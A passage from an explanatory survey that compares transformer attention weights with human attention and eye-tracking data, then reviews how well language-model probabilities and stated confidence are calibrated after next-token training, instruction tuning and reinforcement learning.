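| Priority order | One entry in an order | One order among many | Only if one order governs the rest | Whether the heads' orders combine, and whether the order must be conscious |

The selection-for-action account is the most favourable to the model. Suppose a prompt contains two stories, mixed line by line, and an instruction to repeat only one. A model that does this has selected one story to guide its response, much as the people with headphones select one voice. By Wu's principle, it attends to that story if it counts as a subject and its selecting counts as mental. The bees show that the principle doesn't require a brain like ours. But bees perceive things, and someone who thinks a language model neither perceives nor thinks can accept the principle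 and still deny that the model attends.

This argument doesn't depend on attention weights. If a Mamba model, which has no softmax attention, repeated the right story, we would have just as much reason to say it attends. On this account, the weights are at most part of how a transformer selects, and a weight on an attention sink usually isn't part of the selection. Nearly equal weights don't show that attention is absent, because a head with such weights computes an average, and if Wu is right about the circles, people can attend to averages too.

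A priority order is harder to find in a transformer because there are so many candidates. BERT's 144 heads put the same words in 144 orders. Ranking the words by their influence on the output would give a single order for the whole model, but only for that output. Watzl's order also belongs to a stream of consciousness, so his account, like James's, can't settle the question for anyone who doubts that the model has such a stream.

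### Capacity, control and time

In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with the transformer, which can process every part of its input in parallel if it has enough computing power. They conclude that its attention brings in context rather than solving a problem of limited capacity.

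An attention head mostly doesn't have to select which tokens to process. It computes a score for every token, and a token with a weight of 0.001 takes as much computation as one with a weight of 0.9, even though the weights sum to one and so look like a limited supply. The head's output is more restricted. It is one vector of fixed length whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand, and an average of many different value vectors preserves little about any of them. Concentrating the weight on a few tokens preserves more about those tokens, so the limit on what the head can pass on does favor selection.

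Psychologists also distinguish between *top-down* control, which comes from a person's goals, and *bottom-up* capture by a bright light or a loud noise. The two can conflict, as when people told to look at a particular target look at a more striking object first. Zhao and colleagues describe the transformer's attention as entirely data-driven, with information flowing in one direction from simple features to complex ones.

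That seems too strong for models that follow instructions. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the attention among an ordinary sentence's own words changed when a request such as "Please translate this sentence into German" came before it. The baseline was the difference between two versions of the model Vicuna that had nearly the same training. The requests changed attention by more than this in LLaMA and in Alpaca and Vicuna, which are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. The change shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of the instruction-trained models. Putting five random words before the sentence didn't have that effect.

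An instruction can therefore redirect later processing to suit a task, which is much of what top-down control does. But the task in this experiment was part of the input, whereas a person can decide to look for something without being asked.

Zhao and colleagues go further and say that a transformer has no inherent cognitive states, so its attention can't be deliberate in the way human attention can. The attention formula contains no goals, but neither does a description of how a neuron fires. Whether a model has states that work as goals depends on what its vectors have come to represent during training, which nobody can determine from the formula.

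Timing differs more clearly. People move their eyes several times a second and tend not to return immediately to a place they have just looked at, while a transformer layer computes all its weights at once. Readers can also glance ahead, but in the part of the original transformer that produces the translation, Vaswani and colleagues kept each position from using later ones. They set the scores for those later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

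A transformer works in sequence from layer to layer and from token to token. But the attention formula doesn't penalize a head for attending to the same token every time, and many heads do this with the start marker.

### Do attention weights match where people look?

Many researchers have compared attention weights with eye movements. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used eye-movement recordings from 12 native English speakers to measure the total time they spent looking at each word. It compared these times with attention in BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with improved training) and T5, which turns one text into another.

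For each model, they averaged the weights over the heads of the last layer. They also computed *attention flow*, which is how much could flow from each input word if the weights were the capacities of pipes between layers. The table shows rank correlations with looking time for 48 sentences that people read twice, once normally and once while looking for a particular relation, such as a link between a person and a place.

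| Predictor of looking time | Normal reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, average weight | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| BERT, average weight | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| T5, average weight | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| E-Z Reader, a hand-built model of eye movements | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Rarity of the word | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |

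People's looking times in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.72, and BERT's attention flow came close to that. The correlation for its average attention weights was far lower, and even the best head in the last layer, chosen separately for each sentence, generally did worse than attention flow.

Word rarity correlated with looking time at 0.58 in normal reading, so a measure can match human looking time without involving any attention. People look longer at rare words, and a network trained on word statistics can be expected to treat rare and common words differently. Both could therefore produce similar patterns for different reasons. The results for film reviews are consistent with this. Attention flow there correlated with looking time at only 0.16 among nouns and among verbs, and 0.12 among proper names, so much of the overall match may come from differences between kinds of word.

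Brandl and colleagues also tested whether the words people look at are the ones a model needs to predict the correct label. They gave a version of BERT trained for the task only the top-ranked words, then added more in order and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. Adding words by rarity did worse than adding them at random, although rarity matched human gaze well. Rankings from two small networks trained only for the task did best, though they matched gaze much less well than attention flow did. A ranking can evidently resemble human reading without identifying the words a model needs, and vice versa.

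Eye movements back to earlier words are more comparable to attention in left-to-right models, which also goes to earlier words. Gao and colleagues used recordings of 52 native and 56 non-native speakers reading five science articles. For each layer of a model, they fitted the mixture of attention heads that best predicted how often each reader's eyes jumped from one word to another, then kept the best layer. Because readers differ a lot, the researchers divided the model's score by how well a group's average predicted its individual members' eye movements.

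| Model | Parameters | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 35% | 40% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 53% | 62% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 56% | 64% |
| LLaMA | 30 billion | 63% | 69% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 64% | 70% |

The percentages look high because they are measured against a low maximum. For native readers, the group average accounted for only 0.156 of the variation in one person's eye movements, and 64% of that is about 0.10. Three fixed patterns (always attending to the first word, the previous word or the word itself) together accounted for 0.047. Some of the growth with model size may also come from larger models having more heads per layer, since each head adds a predictor to fit.

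Further training to follow instructions slightly lowered the match, from 53.0% to 52.5% for Alpaca and 51.9% for Vicuna at 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues see the closer match with non-native readers as a sign that the models perceive language imperfectly. That is a large inference to draw from eye movements, particularly as non-native readers also followed the three fixed patterns more closely.

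Better models don't always match human attention more closely. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading chatbot responses and compared them with attention in models from BERT to Llama 3.1. BERT-type models matched best, especially in their first layer, while models that generate text matched better in their middle and upper layers than in their lower ones. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched less well than older Llama models.

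Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, went back to the 52 native readers and compared three language models with versions also trained on images. All the models received only text in the comparison. The image-trained versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted backward eye movements modestly but reliably better on articles held out from the fitting, while the two Mistral versions did not differ significantly. The two models in each pair predicted the readers' brain activity almost equally well overall, even when the image-trained version was better at predicting eye movements.

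The choice of what to compare also favours a match. Brandl and colleagues dropped the first and last tokens of each sentence, and Gao and colleagues and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues both dropped special markers, such as the one at the start. This is reasonable, since readers never saw the markers, but it removes the tokens that often receive the most weight. For transformers, *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used 200 images, reports only the head, out of 32, that best matched where people looked. The selection procedure picked the same head every time, so the match probably isn't a fluke, but a single head doesn't represent the whole model well.

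Even a perfect correlation with human gaze wouldn't show whether a transformer's attention functions like human attention. Gaze is an imperfect record of human attention, because people can attend to something without looking at it. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) also finds a match with human reading in Mamba's internal timesteps, so such a match doesn't require attention weights. Better evidence would come from changing the task for both people and models and checking whether both change in the same way. Brandl and colleagues did part of this, and found that when a task altered where people looked, attention flow didn't reflect the change.

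### Salience and interest

Something salient stands out, but it isn't necessarily interesting, in the sense that a person wants to spend time on it. A car alarm is highly salient, but hardly anyone finds it interesting. A stamp collector may happily study a dull brown stamp that nobody else would notice. Interest gives people a motive to keep paying attention, which can last long after something has stopped standing out.

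Lindsay describes how motives affect attention in people. Drowsy people doing a repetitive task, such as keeping a ball inside part of a screen, have long periods of poor performance. They improve if the task becomes less regular or the promised reward goes up. Human attention evidently depends on what a task is worth to the person. The attention formula in a transformer has no separate term for worth. Queries and keys could carry that information, but a large weight doesn't show that they do. It would be odd, for example, to treat the enormous weights on the start marker as a sign that the model is interested in it.

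How long people look at something isn't a reliable sign that they like it, either. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent slightly longer per word on responses that the dataset's original annotators had rejected. The readers agreed with those annotators only 58% of the time, so they may not have disliked these responses themselves. Still, treating looking time as a measure of approval would, on average, have favored the responses the annotators rejected.

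The same study included three *reward models*, which are networks trained to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. Among common types of language model, these are the most plausible candidates for putting a value on text, but that value is the score, and attention weights are only a step in computing it. Attention in a reward model built on Llama 3.1 also generally matched human reading less well than attention in ordinary Llama 3.1.

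Evidence that a model is interested in something would have to come from its choices and the internal states that produce them. Suppose a model could pick its next task and kept picking puzzles about tides over equally easy puzzles about trains, whatever the wording or order of the options, and even when the train puzzles earned more points. That would look like a preference, though a habit learned from the training text might also explain it.

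Researchers could then search for an internal state that is strong when tides come up and predicts the model's choice. If they strengthened that state while the model was considering trains, and the model began to choose trains, stay with them longer and give up points for them, the state would function partly as interest does in people. If the model only wrote "How fascinating!" more often, they would have found a state that affects its style. The attention weights might be similar in both cases.

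### A model of one's own attention

A system can attend to something without representing that it does. An attention head passes only its output to later layers, so what it attended to could be recovered there only from the effects of that output.

According to Michael Graziano's *attention schema theory*, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a rough model of the body to help control the limbs. This *attention schema* helps the brain predict and control its attention, and understand what other people are attending to. In the theory, conscious experience depends on what the schema contains.

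Normandale and colleagues argue that researchers should test AI systems for an attention schema, because they can inspect and alter a network far more easily than a brain. Some researchers have built such schemas into small artificial agents by giving each one a signal that shows where it and the others are attending, and the agents then cooperated better. In a 2024 study by Premakumar and colleagues, agents with a schema also became easier for others to predict. These results show that a schema is useful to a system that is given one, but not that language models develop one by themselves. As evidence that they do, Normandale and colleagues cite recent reports of large models monitoring and adjusting their attention, but acknowledge that such methods rely on honest self-reports.

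They propose a test with three steps:

1. Look inside the model for a variable that seems to represent what the model is prioritising.
2. Change that variable.
3. Check whether the model's priorities and its description of them both change in the predicted way.

If the model's descriptions only imitated how people write about concentrating, changing the variable should not systematically change them. The test is clearly better than simply asking the model. However, a plain control switch could also pass it if the switch redirected attention and happened to affect the model's wording.

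A schema, unlike a switch, can be inaccurate, so a stricter test would redirect the model's attention while holding the variable fixed. If the variable is a schema, the model's reports of its own attention should then be wrong in the way the variable predicts.

Normandale and colleagues call their proposal a test for consciousness, but they say that modelling one's own attention may not be enough for experience. Passing the test would therefore be evidence of consciousness mainly to people who already accept a theory like Graziano's.

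Critics of such theories object that they explain why a system would *claim* to have experiences but not the experiences themselves, in effect treating them as an illusion. Normandale and colleagues reply that philosophers may have misdescribed experience by calling it private, indescribable and known without error, and suggest that it is a vague, shifting signal about physical processes in the brain. This would remove one reason for thinking that no physical theory could explain experience, but it wouldn't show that an attention schema produces it.

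*Biological naturalists* such as Anil Seth raise a different problem. Attention can handle information about anything, but consciousness may depend on the particular information that living creatures process. A model could then have a perfect attention schema and feel nothing. Normandale and colleagues reply that this view rests more on a lack of evidence than on evidence. But there is just as little evidence that a schema would produce experience in a system without a living body, and the agents' better cooperation isn't evidence that it would.

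## How well do a model's probabilities match how often it is right?

The predictive reading of confidence implies that a model's answer probabilities should be well calibrated, meaning they match how often the model is right. Models trained only to predict text often come close, but most models in everyday use have had further training, which tends to make their answer probabilities too high.

### Three ways to score confidence

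Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 80 to 90%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

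$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are right, so the gap is 0.15. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of them (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

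Altogether, 69 of the 100 answers are right. A model that gave the same answers with 69% confidence in each would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Two other measures help to expose this. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

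$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC measures *discrimination*. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The table applies all three to the same 100 answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
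|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.58 |
| 69% for every answer | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 75% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher is better for AUROC. The last row shows the original model with its overconfidence corrected. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the corrected model does best on it. The original does worst because its overconfidence raises the score more than its slight discrimination lowers it.

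The Brier score is also harder to game than ECE. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin.

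Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and 69% matches neither. It also depends on which set is chosen. Suppose the 100 questions were 50 on geography, with 45 right, and 50 on chemistry, with 24 right. The model that always reports 69% is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but its figure is far too low for geography and far too high for chemistry. A program that printed "69%" after every answer would be equally well calibrated without containing anything that resembles doubt about a particular answer.

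### What next-token training rewards

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. For each token, the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain context continues with token A 70% of the time and with token B otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

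$$L(p)=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

When an outcome occurs 70% of the time, the expected cross-entropy loss for predicting it with probability p is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.7, so training penalises both too much confidence and too little.

A language model's probabilities are predictions about text. If 70% of the documents that name a device's inventor name the same wrong person, a perfect predictor of those documents gives that name a probability of 0.7. The model's probabilities will match the facts only where the text is reliable, or where the model has learned enough about the kind of document to predict what a careful author would write.

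A model also splits probability among different phrasings of the same answer, so the probability of one phrasing isn't the probability of the fact it states.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the question, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A probability of 0.5 could reflect either, and the usual calibration measures do not distinguish between them.

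### Grouping answers by meaning

Measuring agreement across sampled answers avoids the wording problem. A rule or a second language model does the grouping by meaning, and each group's share serves as the probability of that meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

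$$H=-\sum_{C}P(C)\ln P(C)$$

P(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers all mean "Paris" but each is worded differently, the entropy over wordings is 2.30 and the entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, is 0. If seven mean Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.80. Entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the rate of right answers. Researchers studying calibration use the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.7 in the second example.

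In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in more than 650 tests, sampling 50 answers per question. Their models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the questions covered school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia and obscure facts. They compared *base models*, which have only had next-token training, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or one sentence, although nobody had trained them to be.

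Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in its most common meaning. The model could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of that meaning whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, plausibly but without proof, that next-token training finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

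The adjustment is easy only if the network has information about its eventual answer before it produces the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, the Qwen2.5 models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

Base models that worked through mathematics problems step by step were badly calibrated, as we would expect from this account, because their final answer depends on reasoning they haven't yet written. They were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but often well short of 100% of the samples gave it.

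Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that grouping by meaning can fail when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, which gives the wrong answer full agreement. An ambiguous question can also split the samples even when every answer is reasonable, and the grouping step can make errors. Grouping doesn't correct errors learned from the unreliable documents either. A model that has learned the wrong inventor from them will name that person consistently, however it phrases the sentence.

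### From image classifiers to GPT-4

Researchers had found overconfidence in neural networks well before language models became common. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

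They trace this partly to training that continues after a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, when it can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence in those answers. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities on those images became worse. A language model that sees most of its training text only once has less opportunity to reduce its loss this way, which may be one reason base models are better calibrated.

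Guo and colleagues' remedy was *temperature scaling*. They found the single temperature T that gave the lowest loss on labelled examples the network hadn't trained on, then divided all later scores by T. A temperature above 1 lowers an overconfident network's confidence without reordering its options, so its accuracy doesn't change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still called it the simplest and most effective correction after training.

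Using one temperature, T, for a whole dataset can't show which of two equally confident answers is wrong. The method also relies on future questions resembling the examples used to choose T.

An influential early paper from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), found that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions presented in a suitable format. These questions largely avoid the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways, because the whole answer is a single token such as "B".

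A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's answer probabilities were better calibrated than those of the version trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards responses that people prefer. A model that loses calibration in this way can still be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

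The medical paper suggested that calibration may improve with scale. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend among base models giving direct answers, where more accurate models were no better calibrated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

Developers now publish less about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Recent measurements therefore come mostly from smaller models whose weights are public.

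### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of further training from that of the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The two changes usually come together. The study used MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and scored the probability of every option, not only the chosen one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each version, and accuracy for the first and last.

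| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
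| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, the training added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added another 0.027. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma, so knowing which procedure was used isn't enough to predict how large the increase will be.

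Calibration depends on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained to imitate example responses, still with a next-token loss. The third version was also trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, and its calibration was much worse. This fits the mathematics, since a preference loss isn't lowest when probabilities match frequencies.

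Müller and colleagues found that on four sets of multiple-choice questions, many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter for each question. Mistral's models were an exception. Müller and colleagues call this concentration *polarisation* and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. A model that gives each answer it chooses a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time isn't overconfident, and its ECE is zero, but its probabilities don't show which 5% to check. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it only stretches or shrinks existing differences.

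It's less clear whether agreement between sampled answers remains well calibrated after this training. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned or reasoning models, ten per prompt, and tested four measures of confidence. Only agreement was well calibrated. One of the others multiplied together the confidence scores for each token, so it fell close to zero for any long response, right or wrong. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were overconfident even when confidence was measured by agreement.

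The two studies scored answers differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues scored the most common answer to each question. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately, so a model that rejected a wrong option in all ten samples counted as confident and right. Müller and colleagues also summarised their results with a correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if the confidence is always too low.

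### Rewards for being right

Many recent models also learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose again that answer A is right in 70% of the cases that look alike to the model, and B in the rest. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

Suppose answer A is correct in 70% of cases, and a model gives A with probability p. Next-token training would settle at p = 0.7. If the model is instead rewarded for correct answers, its average reward is highest at p = 1. This pushes the model to give A every time, with complete confidence, even though A is wrong in 30% of cases.

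Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the effect in Qwen3-8B with its separate thinking mode turned off. They trained it on mathematics with this kind of reward and tested it on problems from AIME, an American school competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but for long solutions an average of 0.88 is more plausible as a per-token figure.)

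This reward does not favour keeping some probability on alternatives. Ma and colleagues claim to prove something stronger, that the best possible model under it puts all its probability on one correct response, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. They also show that once a model is overconfident, the changes that would most improve its accuracy conflict with those that would most improve its calibration, provided that its confidence is higher when it is right.

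*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the loss of alternatives. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right responses higher probabilities than its wrong ones. After it, both probabilities were higher. The model was less overconfident when training rewarded varied output and more overconfident when training penalized it.

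Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to predict the correct answer token from labelled examples. They trained on 500 questions from one dataset and also tested on a related dataset that they hadn't used for training. The table shows accuracy followed by ECE, both in per cent, for Qwen3-8B. The starting model had apparently already gone through some post-training.

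| Test questions | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (same source as training) | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (same source as training) | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest (new) | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

The ECE fell after reinforcement learning because the model made fewer mistakes while its confidence stayed close to 100%, so the drop does not seem to reflect better calibration. If a model is always almost 100% confident, its ECE is nearly the same as its error rate. After reinforcement learning, the error rates were 16.2, 5.6, 11.2 and 13.8%, each only slightly above the ECE.

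The advantage of supervised fine-tuning may not come only from the loss. The supervised models answered immediately, while the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned first, and reasoning changes what the final probability measures.

### When the model reasons first

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. In 94.6 to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, so it had almost no responses with a lower final-token probability to strengthen.

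To find out why, they took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning on each with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to that answer in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token evidently depends on which answer the reasoning reached. A probability of 0.99 at that point means that the conclusion is clear from the text above it, but the reasoning may still be poor.

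Yaldiz and colleagues then changed the training so that wrong answers pushed the final token's probabilities towards being equal for all the options. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ECE fell on every dataset, by as much as 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy stayed within 3 points. Lowering every confidence would also reduce the ECE of an overconfident model, so AUROC figures would make the result more convincing.

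Some reasoning models end with less extreme probabilities. In Müller and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and ended with extreme probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options at length, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out and were about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better. The Qwen3 result seems to conflict with Yaldiz and colleagues' figures, but Yaldiz and colleagues used smaller Qwen3 models and different questions and prompts. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference between the two groups of models, but those methods aren't public.

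### Unfamiliar questions

The argument that next-token training produces calibration applies only to questions like those in the training text. A temperature chosen on one kind of question may also be wrong for another.

Results on Yaldiz and colleagues' new datasets are mixed. After supervised fine-tuning, ECE was higher on the unfamiliar moderation prompts than on the familiar ones (6.8% against 3.9%), but lower on the unfamiliar commonsense questions than on the familiar ones (4.3% against 6.0%). The unfamiliar commonsense questions were also easier, with accuracy about ten points higher, which alone improves the calibration of any overconfident model. A fairer test would match the familiar and unfamiliar questions for difficulty.

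*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers substantially worsened calibration on subjects outside the training data, while adding a reward for calibration improved it. That method has the model write out its confidence, so the result doesn't show that the underlying answer probabilities improved in the same way.

### The same answer after a different prompt

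The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt, even when the model, question and answer stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five instruction-tuned models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the length-adjusted probability of those exact words after two prompts. One was the question alone. The other was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

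| Text before the answer | Average probability | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is almost identical in the two rows, but the errors go in opposite directions. The average probability was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

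More importantly, the AUROC rose in every combination, so the probabilities after the original prompt were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Raising all the probabilities without changing the order of the answers would have left the AUROC the same. The shift also appeared in larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, and it was weaker in base models.

Most of the difference came from adding a request for a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's part of the chat to the assistant's had little effect. This fits the wording problem, because a chat model that receives only a question may be about to write a full sentence, which makes a bare "Paris" an unlikely way to start.

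Kim and Kang also had each model answer the same questions under a second prompt, then compared the probabilities of the two sets of answers. When the model was given only the question, the probabilities differed by 0.008 on average. When it was given the first prompt, the answers it had produced under that prompt had a probability 0.187 higher than those from the second. Part of a high answer probability therefore reflects only that the model produced the answer under the same prompt.

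## Why does a model's stated confidence differ from its probabilities?

A model generates its stated confidence as text, so the number depends both on which numbers tend to follow questions like "How sure are you?" in the training data and on anything the network has computed about the answer.

### Asking in numbers or words

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of asking a model for its confidence. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct. A two-stage version asks for the probability only after the model has answered. Another asks for several guesses, each with a probability, and the one rated most likely becomes the answer. The model can also choose from a list of phrases that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

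Researchers have to turn phrases that express confidence into numbers before they can measure calibration. Tian and colleagues first based each phrase's number on a survey of what 123 people took it to mean. They then used the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen that phrase. For GPT-4 on science exam questions, this change cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.148 to 0.028.

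Models also hedge without prompting. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a reply as a series of assertions, some stated flatly and some softened by words such as "I think". It calls the reply faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's internal confidence in it. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, so a reply can have either property without the other.

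### Early results that conflicted

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

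| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One fixed confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The model's stated confidence did best on questions with several right answers and worst on multiplication and division, where it was no better than a fixed confidence. Its advantage on the first set makes sense because the answer probability is split among the right answers, while the stated number applies to whichever answer the model gave.

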